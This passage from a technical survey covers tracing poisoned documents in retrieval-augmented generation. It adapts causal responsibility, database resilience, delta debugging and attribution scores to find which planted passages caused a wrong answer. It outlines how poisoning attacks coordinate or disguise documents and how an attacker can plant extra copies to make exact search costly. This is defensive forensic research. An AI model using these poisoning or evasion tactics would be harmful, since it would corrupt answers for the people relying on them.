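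The value of t depends on the attack. PoisonedRAG is designed so that each document works alone (t = 1), and the evidence suggests that they usually do. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-70B, Dahal and Xiong found that a single planted passage was enough in all 95 cases where the attacker's answer appeared. Across their Mistral-7B settings, it was enough in at least 94% of such cases. A minimum removal set should then contain nearly all the poisoned documents that can reach the context. But sound documents can raise t, because a passage that works alone may fail when several others contradict it.

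Even removing every poisoned passage does not always change the answer. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, the attack changed 90 of 100 answers to the one the attacker wanted, and removing all five passages reversed 87 of those. In the other three cases, the model still gave the false answer with no planted text in the context.

Several attacks published in 2026 coordinate their documents, and they would affect t in different ways. *TopoGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, describes "split-knowledge" attacks, in which each document looks harmless and the generator goes wrong only when it combines them. *InceptionRAG* (2026) develops an attack on the same principle. If such an attack needs all its pieces, t equals M. A minimum removal set then contains one piece and leaves the others, but deleting each document separately would find every piece in the context.

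*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varies the style of the poisoned documents so that filters looking for similar texts won't group them, and uses one document to cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. Each document must still support the false answer by itself, which should keep t low. Removing a single document would then tend not to change the answer, while a minimum removal set would contain most of the poisoned documents. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) spreads adversarial content over several documents that are each mostly harmless, and t could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to M. An investigator who doesn't know the attack therefore has reason both to test single removals and to search for a minimum set.

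### Overdetermination and the but-for test

Deleting a document to see whether the answer changes is a version of the law's "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the test's limits with a forest fire. Lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needed both, each passes the test, but if either would have been enough, neither passes, even though both were causes. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it also occurs with interchangeable documents, because deleting one leaves another that produces the same answer.

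Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the same problem with an election won by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them caused it. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, solve this by looking for a contingency, a hypothetical change to other facts under which the outcome would depend on the candidate cause. For any one of the 11 voters, if five of the others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and that voter would have been decisive, so all 11 are causes.

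A contingency is a set Γ of other documents to delete first. Document d is a cause if the wrong answer remains after the investigator deletes Γ but disappears when they also delete d. If documents a and b are interchangeable, both count as causes, because each becomes decisive once the other is deleted.

Wright's NESS test, from law, is another way to handle such cases. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the contingency approach. The test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. If it takes three of five poisoned documents to produce the answer, any three form a set that is no longer sufficient when one is removed, so all five count as causes.

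Chockler and Halpern turn the yes-or-no verdict into a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes that makes the candidate decisive. A voter in the 11–0 election has responsibility 1/6, while one in a 6–5 election has responsibility 1. In the threshold model, the investigator has to delete M − t other poisoned documents before the next deletion flips the answer, so each poisoned document has responsibility

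ρ = 1/(M − t + 1).

With M = 5 and t = 3, all five poisoned documents score 1/3 and every sound document scores zero. A minimum set, however, includes only three of the five and arbitrarily leaves out the other two.

By the same reasoning, an investigator can find the two poisoned documents that a minimum set leaves behind. After finding three documents whose removal flips the answer, the investigator puts one back. Exactly three poisoned documents now remain, so the wrong answer returns and each of the three is necessary for it. Deleting the documents in this new context one at a time will identify all three, which takes K replays.

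The smallest removal set can miss a poisoned document when the poisoned documents are not equally strong. Halpern gives an example in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under his 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause, although he notes that the law would typically call the second a contributing cause. Likewise, an attacker might plant one document that can produce the false answer alone and a weaker one that cannot. Deleting the stronger document changes the answer, but deleting the weaker one never does, so no removal test on that question would find the weaker document.

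Responsibility scores also don't divide the blame among documents. Two documents that work only together each score 1, and two interchangeable documents each score 1/2. *AUDITA* (2026), which applies the same measure to messages between AI agents, makes this point and adds that scoring redundant commands at 1/2 each avoids picking an arbitrary culprit. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intent out of the measure, so an honest mistake and a planted falsehood can receive the same score.

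### Backup documents in the ranking

The but-for test also fails in cases that philosophers call preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, even though her throw clearly broke it.

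Rankings produce the same pattern. Suppose K = 1 and the two highest-ranked documents are both poisoned. If the operator deletes the first from the corpus, the second replaces it and the wrong answer persists, so the first appears not to have mattered.

Halpern's 2015 definition handles preemption by holding some actual facts fixed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so the test keeps it from hitting, and under that condition the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown. Context removal is similar because no other document replaces the one removed. Deleting the top document from the prompt leaves the generator with no documents, and if it then abstains, the test correctly identifies that document as the cause. The second document did not cause this answer, since it was never in the prompt, but an operator cleaning up the corpus still needs to delete both.

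Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, find the same weakness in methods for explaining networks of competing arguments, where rejecting one argument can reactivate another route to the same conclusion. Their remedy is also to hold selected arguments at their actual status. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the same criticism more broadly, to counterfactual explanations in machine learning that change the suspected cause and hold nothing else fixed.

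Halpern's definition also treats overdetermined outcomes differently. If the lightning and the match would each have started the fire alone, the test of the match can't assume there was no lightning, so the two together are the cause and each is only part of it. For documents in a fixed context, the causes in this sense are the removal sets that contain no smaller removal set. If all five poisoned documents are in the context and the threshold is three, each of the ten possible trios is a cause, and each of the five documents belongs to at least one trio. A search that returns a single minimum set therefore finds only one of the ten causes.

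### The fewest deletions in a database

Database researchers have long studied a problem closely related to finding the minimum removal set, in which a user wants to know which records produced a surprising query result. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) adapted contingencies and responsibility to this setting in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*. A record is a counterfactual cause if deleting it removes the result, and an actual cause if it becomes counterfactual after some contingency set Γ is deleted. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + |Γ|) for the smallest such Γ.

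In one example, a user looks up the genres of films by directors named Burton, with Tim Burton in mind, and is surprised to see "Musical" in the results. The film *Sweeney Todd* has responsibility 1/3, because deleting the records of two other directors named Burton leaves it as the only support for that result. The records of all three directors also score 1/3, so the user can see that the query matched three different people. *Manon Lescaut*, a film by one of the other two, scores only 1/5. Deleting any single record leaves "Musical" in the results, so testing records one at a time would have found nothing.

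Meliou and colleagues also let the user rule out some records as causes. Traceback could treat documents from a vetted source the same way. If a planted document works only with a vetted one, this rule leaves the planted document as the only minimum removal set. But the rule will hide the poison if an attacker has compromised the vetted source.

*A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2015) defines a query's resilience as the smallest number of deletions that make it false. This is the database counterpart of the size of a minimum removal set. Responsibility differs because it concerns one chosen record and requires the query to stay true until that record is deleted. In one of the paper's examples, deleting a single record makes the query false, so the resilience is 1. Deleting another record makes the query false only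 after two other deletions, so that record's responsibility is 1/3, and a search for the smallest deletion set would not return it.

They also show why the smallest deletion may not be the best one. In their example, deleting one record removes the unwanted result but also a second result that the user may want to keep, while deleting two different records removes only the unwanted one. An operator choosing between removal sets could likewise rerun a sample of other questions to see which deletions spoil good answers. When a planted document and a sound one produce the bad answer only in combination, deleting either one stops it, so the two removal sets are the same size. This test would often favour deleting the planted one.

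Finding the smallest deletion can be hard even in a database. Freire and colleagues studied conjunctive queries that use each table only once. Conjunctive queries look for records that meet several conditions at once. If the query contains a particular arrangement of three tables, finding the resilience is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Otherwise, an algorithm can find it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the database. Responsibility is sometimes harder to compute than resilience. Freire and colleagues also corrected the 2010 paper, which had classed certain hard queries as easy. *A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming* (2022) later gave one optimisation method for both quantities.

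These algorithms exploit the known structure of the query, and a generator has no comparable known structure. Deleting more records also never restores a lost result of a conjunctive query, but deleting more documents can restore a language model's lost answer, as the Sydney example showed. An investigator therefore can't rule out a large set of deletions just because a smaller set inside it worked or failed, and checking each set takes at least one run of the generator.

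## Searching for the smallest removal set

The most direct way to find a minimum removal set is to test sets in order of size, starting with the smallest. RAGE, a 2024 tool by Rorseth and colleagues, appears to be the first to do this for RAG answers. It finds the smallest set among the retrieved documents, but the number of tests grows quickly as the prompt gets longer. Searches that use fewer tests, mostly borrowed from software debugging, can return a larger set than necessary.

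### Testing sets in order of size

RAGE deletes each document from the prompt in turn and runs the generator on the rest. If no single deletion changes the answer, it tries every pair, then every set of three, and so on. It stops when the answer changes or when it reaches a maximum number of tests. Because it tests all smaller sets first, when it finds a set that changes the answer, no smaller removal set exists in that prompt. If it reaches the maximum first, the investigator learns only that none of the tested sets changes the answer.

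Among sets of equal size, RAGE first tests the ones whose documents have the highest total relevance score. The user can choose to score each document by the retriever's similarity score or by the generator's attention. Attention weights determine how much each part of the prompt feeds into the output, and RAGE sums them over the whole document. They aren't available when the operator rents the generator from a vendor. Retrieval scores should often work well in a poisoning case, because the attacker wrote the documents to rank highly. A bad order leads to more tests but doesn't affect the size of the set that the search eventually finds.

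The search can run top-down or bottom-up. A top-down search starts from the full prompt and looks for the fewest documents to delete. A bottom-up search starts with no documents and looks for the fewest to add so that the generator gives a chosen answer. If the chosen answer is the reported one, the result is the smallest set of documents sufficient to produce the error.

Both searches are worth running. If either of two documents can produce the wrong answer alone, the bottom-up search finds one of them while testing single documents, but the top-down search has to test pairs. If the wrong answer appears only when both documents are present, the top-down search stops after finding one of them, while the bottom-up search returns the pair.

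Rorseth and colleagues presented RAGE as a demonstration, with worked examples on a small Llama 2 model and no figures for accuracy or speed. In one example, a user asks how many times Novak Djokovic won a Player of the Year award between 2010 and 2019, and supplies one document per year. RAGE returns the five documents for the years he won. A bottom-up search has to test 385 smaller sets before its first set of five.

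The search stops the first time the answer changes, so random variation in the answers can make it stop at a harmless document. The investigator should therefore rerun the query with the chosen set removed before relying on that set.

### The cost for retrieved documents

For n documents, the number of sets with at most s members is

C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, s),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i documents from n. With ten documents, sizes one to three take 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 tests, and testing every possible set takes 1,023. With five documents there are only 31 sets altogether. At the usual K = 5, then, an investigator with the logged prompt has little reason to use anything cleverer than exhaustive testing, even with ten replays per set.

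In their 2025 paper on rules, Rorseth and colleagues measured how much computation a more demanding search takes. An omission rule requires the outcome to hold whenever certain documents are missing, regardless of what else is missing. The paper also defines retention rules, which require the outcome to hold whenever certain documents are present. To find all the omission rules, the algorithm starts by deleting every document, then tries smaller deletions. If deleting a set fails to produce the outcome, no subset of it can be a valid rule, so the algorithm skips them all. If deleting every document fails, the search ends after one call.

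The experiment used 50 HotpotQA questions and GPT-5-mini. With ten documents per question, finding all omission rules took about 250 calls and finding all retention rules took about 500, compared with 1,024 for testing every combination. The paper gives ten documents as the practical limit for the method and a few minutes as the estimated time for a search of that size.

Sampling noise had little effect in these tests. The researchers set the temperature to 1.0 on three commercial models, asked each question up to ten times, and took a majority vote. The accuracy of the rules was almost the same with one sample as with ten. Nearly all the omission rules they found were valid, but they missed many that should have held, mainly because the models could answer without the documents. The questions were short and factual, and longer answers may well vary more.

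For longer prompts, the same paper describes how to merge documents into groups. In its case study, an analyst has 50 adversarial documents and wants to know which combinations make a system output a forbidden string. The script tests all 50 as one block, splits the block in two, finds which blocks the output depends on, discards the rest and splits again. It identifies a pair of documents that work only together in at most 78 calls, whereas testing every single document and every pair would take up to 1,275. The method reduces the number of calls this way only when a few documents are responsible, because otherwise it can discard few blocks.

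### Extending the search to the whole corpus

Both tools search only the documents in the prompt. Extending the search to the whole corpus seems impractical at first, because the Natural Questions corpus alone contains about 3.6 trillion pairs of passages.

However, almost none of these pairs can be a minimum removal set, as the bound below shows. The bound is derived here rather than taken from a paper. It assumes that the retriever scores each document independently, so deleting a document moves later ones up but never reorders them.

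Let S be an inclusion-minimal removal set of m documents, and let d be any one of them.

1. Put d back and leave the other m − 1 documents deleted. Because S is inclusion-minimal, the reported answer returns.
2. The context must therefore have changed. Adding d to the corpus can change the context only if the retriever returns d.
3. So d is among the K highest-ranked documents that remain. At most K − 1 remaining documents and m − 1 deleted ones rank above it.
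4. In the original ranking, d therefore stands at position K + m − 1 or higher.

A minimum removal set is always inclusion-minimal, so the bound applies to it. The search has to test single documents only from the first K in the ranking, pairs only from the first K + 1, sets of three only from the first K + 2, and so on. Up to size s, that makes

C(K, 1) + C(K + 1, 2) + … + C(K + s − 1, s) = C(K + s, s) − 1

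tests. For K = 5, all sizes up to five need at most 5 + 15 + 35 + 70 + 126 = 251 tests. For K = 50, sizes up to three need 50 + 1,275 + 22,100 = 23,425. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula.

In the Sydney example, where K is 3, the third poisoned document ranks fourth, so it is outside the context. A pair of removals can still include it, and all three minimum removal sets come from the first four documents.

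Searching the whole corpus this way takes surprisingly few more tests than searching the prompt. The table gives the maximum number of tests needed for sets of up to three documents.

| Documents retrieved (K) | Deleting from the prompt | Deleting from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 55 |
| 10 | 175 | 285 |
| 20 | 1,350 | 1,770 |
| 50 | 20,875 | 23,425 |

An attacker can make exact search take more tests by planting more documents. Suppose K is 5 and ten planted documents rank in the first ten places, each able to produce the false answer on its own, whatever else is in the context. The smallest removal set then contains all ten, and finding it could take 3,002 tests. With twenty planted documents, it could take 53,129. Exact search is realistic for small attacks, but an attacker who knows the operator uses it can make it impractical with little effort.

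The bound also fails in many deployed systems because their retrieval has further stages. A reranker usually takes the retriever's first N candidates, say 50, and keeps the best five. When the operator deletes one candidate, the document in 51st place becomes a candidate, and the reranker may move it to the top. If that document is poisoned, the operator has to delete it as well, although the retriever ranked it far below position K + m − 1 = 6.

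Applying the argument to the candidate pool instead of the final context fixes it and gives a limit of N + m − 1. A system that keeps five documents out of 50 candidates can then take as much work to search as one with K = 50.

Diversity rules cause a similar problem. If a system accepts only one passage per website, it may skip hundreds of passages to fill five places, so a document that matters can have a very low similarity rank. If the rule applies only within a fixed pool of candidates, the limit based on N still holds.

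Some retrievers also slightly violate the assumption that documents are scored independently. BM25, the keyword-based method in RAGE, uses the average document length and the number of documents that contain each word, and both change slightly with every deletion. Removing three documents from a corpus of millions has a tiny effect, but it could swap the ranks of two nearly tied documents. Approximate vector indexes, which trade some accuracy for speed, may also return a slightly different set of documents after a deletion.

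### Cheaper searches

When exhaustive testing is impractical, the investigator can look for a removal set that is inclusion-minimal but perhaps not the smallest. The simplest method is a greedy search, in which the investigator deletes documents one at a time, most suspicious first, until the answer changes. They then put each deleted document back in turn and delete it again only if the reported answer returns. This second stage is needed because the first usually deletes some harmless documents. With n documents, the two stages take at most 2n tests, or 20 for a prompt with ten documents.

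Greedy search can miss a smaller set. In the earlier example, the false answer appears when document a is present with b or c. If the order puts b and c first, the search ends with both deleted, although deleting a alone would have been enough.

Delta debugging, Zeller and Hildebrandt's method for cutting down inputs that crash a program, works on blocks of elements. An investigator can find a removal set with its main algorithm, ddmin, by reversing the usual test so that the elements are deletions and the goal is a small set of them that still changes the answer. Zeller reverses the test in the same way in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, for a program that crashed a compiler. Switching on all 31 compiler options in a list prevented the crash, and seven tests reduced the list to one option that was enough by itself.

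Applied to documents, ddmin works as follows.

1. Start with a set of documents whose joint deletion changes the answer, and split it into two halves.
2. Delete each half separately. If one deletion changes the answer, continue with that half alone.
3. If neither does, split the set into four blocks. Test each block alone, and then test the whole set without each block. Continue with any smaller set that works.
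4. If nothing works, double the number of blocks and repeat, until each block is a single document. Stop when putting back any one document restores the reported answer.

The last step makes the result inclusion-minimal. In the best case, where one document is responsible and every set that contains it works, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, or about 11 for 50 documents. The worst case is n² + 3n tests, or 2,650 for 50 documents. For five documents, the worst case is 40, more than the 31 tests needed to try every non-empty set. In Zeller's example with eight elements, three of which are needed, ddmin finds them in 19 different tests. Testing sets from smallest to largest could take up to 92.

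He also shows how to look for a second cause. After finding one option that prevented the compiler crash, he took it off the list and ran the search again. Another seven tests found a second option, and the remaining 29 options had no effect. An investigator can do the same by leaving the first removal set in the prompt and searching among the other documents. If a planted document and a sound one produce the error only in combination, the first search returns one of them and the second returns the other. Someone then has to read both, but the planted document is among them.

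Sensible grouping can reduce the number of tests considerably. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, searched 8,721 changes to a debugging program's code for the one that had broken it. This took 470 tests without grouping, 289 when they grouped changes by file and directory, and 97 when they grouped them by function. Documents can also be grouped, for example by the account that uploaded them or the website they came from, and documents planted by one attacker will often share a group.

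Such groups may differ greatly in size. *WDD* (2024) points out that ddmin treats large and small blocks alike, although a large block is more likely to contain something that matters, and proposes weighting elements to correct for this. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) analyses another variant, which keeps a running probability for each element. In traceback, those probabilities could start higher for documents added shortly before the first complaint.

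QuickXplain, published in 2004 for finding contradictions in sets of constraints, usually needs the fewest tests. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains it in general terms and formally proves that it works. The algorithm first checks that deleting all the candidates changes the answer, then splits them into two halves. If deleting the first half alone changes the answer, it ignores the second half. Otherwise, it keeps the first half deleted and searches the second half for the documents that are also needed. With those deleted, it then searches the first half for the rest. Each search splits its list in the same way.

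If the final set has k documents, the search takes at most about 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k tests, or roughly 30 for three documents out of 50. The order of the list affects the result because the algorithm discards the second half whenever the first half is enough. Suspicious documents should therefore go first. If the answer depends on a planted document and a sound one together, this order makes the algorithm return the planted one.

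| Search | Most tests, 10 documents | Most tests, 50 documents | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every set of up to three | 175 | 20,875 | Smallest set, if it has three documents or fewer |
| Greedy, then putting back once | 20 | 100 | Inclusion-minimal if removal is monotone |
| ddmin | 130 | 2,650 | Inclusion-minimal |
| QuickXplain, final set of three | about 16 | about 30 | Inclusion-minimal if removal is monotone |

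Running a faster search first can also shorten an exact one. If QuickXplain returns a removal set of three documents, the minimum can't be larger than three, so the investigator only has to test single documents and pairs to check for a smaller set. Under corpus removal, that takes at most 1,325 tests instead of 23,425 with K = 50, and at most 20 with K = 5.

Research on faulty sets of requirements offers another way to find a true minimum. *An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (2021) describes the standard approach, which uses QuickXplain to find a minimal conflict, a set of requirements that contradict each other but would no longer do so if any one were dropped. Every repair must delete at least one member of every conflict, so the method creates a separate branch for deleting each member of the first conflict. In each branch, it looks for another conflict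 among the remaining requirements and branches again in the same way, until no conflict is left.

In traceback, a conflict corresponds to a minimal set of documents that is sufficient for the wrong answer. In the example with a, b and c, the conflicts are {a, b} and {a, c}. Deleting a resolves both, but deleting b leaves {a, c}, which requires another deletion. If the search explores short branches first, it finds {a} before {b, c}. Each step requires a new run of QuickXplain, so the amount of computation depends on how many separate combinations can produce the error.

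### When deleting more documents brings the answer back

Two of the guarantees in the table depend on monotonicity. Removal is monotone if, whenever deleting a set changes the answer, deleting any set that contains it also changes the answer. Rodler's proof relies on this assumption, which is reasonable for logical constraints because dropping a constraint can't create a contradiction.

Language models don't behave this way, as the Sydney example showed for deletions from the prompt. The same is true for deletions from the corpus. Deleting p1 and p2 changes the answer, but if b1, b2 and b3 are deleted as well, only p3 is left and the answer returns to "Sydney".

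The same small example, with deletion from the prompt, shows how this affects QuickXplain. The prompt contains p1, p2 and b1, and deleting either poisoned document alone changes the answer. Suppose the investigator lists the documents in the order b1, p1, p2, and the algorithm splits them into b1 and the other two. The tests go as follows.

| Documents deleted | What is left | Answer | What the algorithm concludes |
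|---|---|---|---|
| b1, p1, p2 | nothing | Canberra | A removal set exists |
| b1 | p1, p2 | Sydney | Something in the second half is needed |
| b1, p1 | p2 | Sydney | p2 is needed |
| b1, p2 | p1 | Sydney | p1 is needed |
| p1, p2 | b1 | Canberra | b1 is not needed |

The algorithm returns p1 and p2, although deleting one of them is enough. It tested each one with b1 already removed, which made both appear necessary. The error is useful here because both documents are poisoned, but in other cases it could add a harmless document to the list.

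Removing the set that QuickXplain returns still changes the answer, even without monotonicity, because the algorithm discards documents only after a test has shown that deleting the others is enough. Without monotonicity, however, the set may include documents that did not need to be removed. To find them, the investigator puts each document in the set back, one at a time, and starts again with the smaller set whenever one turns out to be unnecessary. The results of greedy search need the same check, since a document that was needed early in the second stage may stop being needed after others have returned. Checking a set of ten documents this way takes at most 55 tests.

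ddmin already includes such a check, so its result is inclusion-minimal whether or not removal is monotone. But one popular shortcut for it is unsafe. Cleve and Zeller note that monotonicity lets ddmin skip any set that lies inside one already known to fail, which brings the worst case down from quadratic to linear in the number of elements. With documents, the skipped set may be the one that works. In the table above, deleting b1 and p1 together fails, and an investigator who used the shortcut would never test p1 alone.

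Both algorithms also need a starting set whose removal changes the answer, and removing every document may not change it. If the generator learned the false claim in training, it may give the same wrong answer with no documents, even though it would answer correctly given the sound ones. QuickXplain would then report that no removal set exists. In such cases, it is better to start by removing only the documents that support the reported answer and keeping those that contradict it.

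Searching in order of size avoids these problems because it doesn't use the result for one set to draw conclusions about another. The K + m − 1 bound doesn't require monotonicity either, only that returning one document from a minimum removal set to the context restores the error. Rorseth and colleagues' rule search is also safe, because an omission rule must hold under every further deletion. If the rule fails for one set, it therefore fails for all of that set's subsets, however erratic the generator is.

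### The same search in training data

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) studied a similar problem for classifiers in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. They looked for the fewest training examples whose removal would flip a particular prediction. Testing a removal would have meant retraining the model, so they estimated how much the predicted probability would change without each example. They then added up the estimates, starting with the examples whose removal would move the probability furthest toward the decision threshold, until the total change was enough to cross it.

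A second version of the method recalculates the estimates for the examples it has selected and often finds a smaller set among them. For a classifier using features from the language model BERT on a dataset of student essays, the average set shrank from 484 examples to 135. The first version's sets were therefore often far from minimal, and the second version's aren't guaranteed to be minimal either.

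Some of the sets did not flip the prediction when the researchers removed them and retrained the model. For tweets with BERT features, the second method produced a set for 90% of the test cases, but removing it flipped the prediction in only 68% of all test cases, so about a quarter of the sets failed. The first method's larger sets worked in 73% of cases. On movie reviews with simple word counts, essentially every set worked. All these results are for logistic regression, a simple model chosen because the estimates work well on it.

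Adding up individual effects would be riskier in RAG. Deleting only one of two interchangeable documents has no effect, so their effects add up to zero and the method would find no removal set, even though deleting both would work. TracLLM, a tool for tracing answers to passages in long prompts, reduces this risk by scoring groups of passages as it narrows its search. An advantage of RAG is that the investigator can check any proposed set with a few replays, so the final result need not be an unverified estimate.

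Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest another use for their sets, which is contesting an unfair grade from an automated system. The person graded could point to the few training examples behind the grade and argue that they were mislabelled or irrelevant. They concede that several different sets may flip the same prediction, which would complicate such an appeal, and that an influential example need not be faulty.

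A follow-up, *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023), searched for the fewest training labels to change instead of the fewest examples to delete. One of its experiments, on loan data, gives some idea of how often the influential examples are the planted ones. The researchers gave 40% of applicants an arbitrary tag, then falsely labeled 90% of the creditworthy tagged applicants as defaulters. When the resulting model misjudged a tagged applicant, an average of 60% of the examples that needed relabeling to flip the prediction were corrupted, compared with 23% for untagged applicants. The small sets did point towards the tampering, but they also contained many uncorrupted examples, even for tagged applicants.

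## Scoring each document's contribution instead of searching sets

A context of 50 documents contains too many sets to test them all. It takes less computation to give each document a contribution score, an estimate of how much it contributed to the reported answer. The investigator then runs the greedy search described earlier, deleting documents from the highest score down until the answer flips, then putting back any whose removal wasn't needed to flip it.

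Most methods score documents without generating new answers. They give the model a changed prompt followed by the reported answer, and compute the probability the model assigns to that answer. This takes one pass through the model and can reveal a document's influence even when deleting it wouldn't change the answer. Let v(T) be this probability when the context contains only the documents in T, and let C be the original context. Vendors may not expose these probabilities. Each probability is also for one exact wording, so v falls if the model switches to a paraphrase of the same answer.

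### Three standard scores

Leave-one-out is the simplest score. It is the drop in probability when one document is missing:

s(d) = v(C) − v(C \ {d}).

Scoring n documents by removing each one in turn takes n + 1 passes. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) uses a version based on the log-probability per token and keeps every document's label fixed during the tests, so that renumbered citations don't affect the result. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by scoring large blocks of text before small ones and by using a smaller model in place of the generator, although smaller substitutes gave less faithful scores.

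The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For a document d it is

φ(d) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {d}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over every set T of the other documents. In words, add the documents to an empty prompt in random order, note how much the probability rises when d arrives, and average over all orders. The exact calculation needs 2ⁿ passes, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders or sets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) limits the number of sampled sets to 2ⁿ or 10n, whichever is smaller. That is all 32 sets for five documents, but only 100 of the 1,024 for ten.

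Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit a simple model that predicts the effect of any deletion. The method has four steps.

1. Delete a random selection of documents, keeping each with probability one half, and record v. Repeat m times.
2. Convert each v to log-odds, ln(v / (1 − v)), which can take any value instead of only those between 0 and 1.
3. Fit the formula b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ to these log-odds, where xᵢ is 1 if document i was present and 0 if not. The fitting procedure, called Lasso, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
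4. Use wᵢ as the score of document i.

The penalty is useful because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the sources were 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough to score them. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. The formula assumes that effects always add up this way.

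| Score | Model passes for n documents | For n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 51 |
| Shapley, exact | 2ⁿ | about 10¹⁵ |
| Shapley, 20 sampled orders | about 20n | about 1,000 |
| ContextCite, default setting | 64 | 64 |

### Two interchangeable documents

Suppose documents a and b can each produce the wrong answer alone. Then v is 0 for an empty context and 1 if either document is present. Leave-one-out gives

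s(a) = v({a, b}) − v({b}) = 1 − 1 = 0,

and s(b) is also 0. This is the overdetermination problem again.

The Shapley value avoids this error by averaging a document's contribution over both orders in which a and b can be added. Adding a first raises the probability from 0 to 1, while adding it after b changes nothing, so φ(a) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. By symmetry, φ(b) is also ½.

The table compares this with a pair of documents that work only together. It includes one more score, the probability of the answer when the document is the only one in the context.

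| | Leave-one-out | Document alone | Shapley | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 2 |
| Both are needed | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 1 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, although one takes twice as many deletions as the other. More generally, if the context contains M poisoned documents and the wrong answer needs any t of them, each has a Shapley value of 1/M whatever t is. For example, five poisoned documents each score 1/5 whether the investigator has to delete one of them or all five. The investigator can use the scores to decide which documents to suspect, but needs a removal test to find out how many to delete.

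ContextCite can also miss interchangeable documents if it takes too few samples. When five documents are each sufficient to produce the answer, any one of them matters only if the other four are missing, which happens in an average of one in 16 random deletions. The default 64 samples would include about four such cases.

### Deleting similar evidence together

RAGonite, a system by Saha Roy and colleagues, fixes leave-one-out by clustering the retrieved passages and table rows by content and deleting one cluster at a time. A cluster's score is 1 minus the average answer similarity described earlier. If a and b are near-copies, they fall into the same cluster, so deleting it removes the claim altogether. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with closed models. Explaining an answer took about two seconds.

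They tested it on 364 questions about public wiki pages, counting a result as correct if the top-scoring evidence came from the page that held the answer. Accuracy was 77.2% for picking the evidence most similar to the answer, 79.1% for single removals and 79.9% with clusters. Clustering got about three more questions right than single removals. It raised accuracy from 78.0% to 82.1% when the answer was in a list, but lowered it from 84.7% to 80.6% when the answer was in a passage. The test contained no planted duplicates, where clustering might have helped more.

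Clustering can miss interchangeable documents that are worded differently, such as those in *Divide and Doubt*. It can also make a clean document look poisoned. If an attacker copies a genuine page and changes one figure, the copy and the original may be put in the same cluster and share a score.

RAGonite's final percentages can also mislead, because the system rescales the scores to add up to 100% even if no cluster had much effect. In one case from the paper, the top cluster gets 20% and five others get about 16% each. RAGonite also has a setting that exaggerates such differences for users. An investigator should look at the scores from before the rescaling.

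### TracLLM: scoring groups, then splitting them

Sampling enough orders to estimate Shapley values is slow for long contexts. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) saves time by discarding most of the context early. The investigator chooses k, the number of documents to report, and the search proceeds as follows.

1. Split the context in half, and keep halving the groups until there are more than k.
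2. Score each group as though it were a single document.
3. Keep the k groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. Halve the remaining groups and return to step 2, until each of the k groups kept is a single document.

With 50 documents and k = 5, the first round scores eight groups of six or seven documents, and the next three rounds score at most ten groups each. At 20 sampled orders per round, this takes up to about 760 passes instead of 1,000, and the prompts get shorter each round. The savings are larger for longer contexts. For stories averaging 18,409 words, cut into 100-word passages, TracLLM took about 11 minutes per answer, while ordinary Shapley sampling took 71.

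TracLLM runs this search with three scores (leave-one-out, document alone and Shapley), doubles the leave-one-out scores, and then gives each document its highest score. Taking the maximum works for both cases in the table above because at least one of the scores is 1 in each case.

It also changes the Shapley average to use only the largest 20% of a document's effects. Suppose the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" depends on one document comparing Alice with Bob and another comparing Bob with Charlie. Each has an effect only if the other is already in the prompt, so a plain average understates both effects. In a test with five poisoned documents, the change raised the Shapley version's precision from 78% to 90%.

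Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible document if the wrong answer appears exactly when all of them are present, or exactly when at least one is. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and a k at least as large as the number of responsible documents.

It doesn't cover thresholds in between. Suppose the wrong answer needs any three of four poisoned documents, and the first split puts three in one group and the fourth in another. The group of three produces the answer by itself, so the fourth document never changes the answer. All three scores for the fourth document's group are zero, and TracLLM may discard that document in the first round.

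### AttnTrace: reading the model's attention

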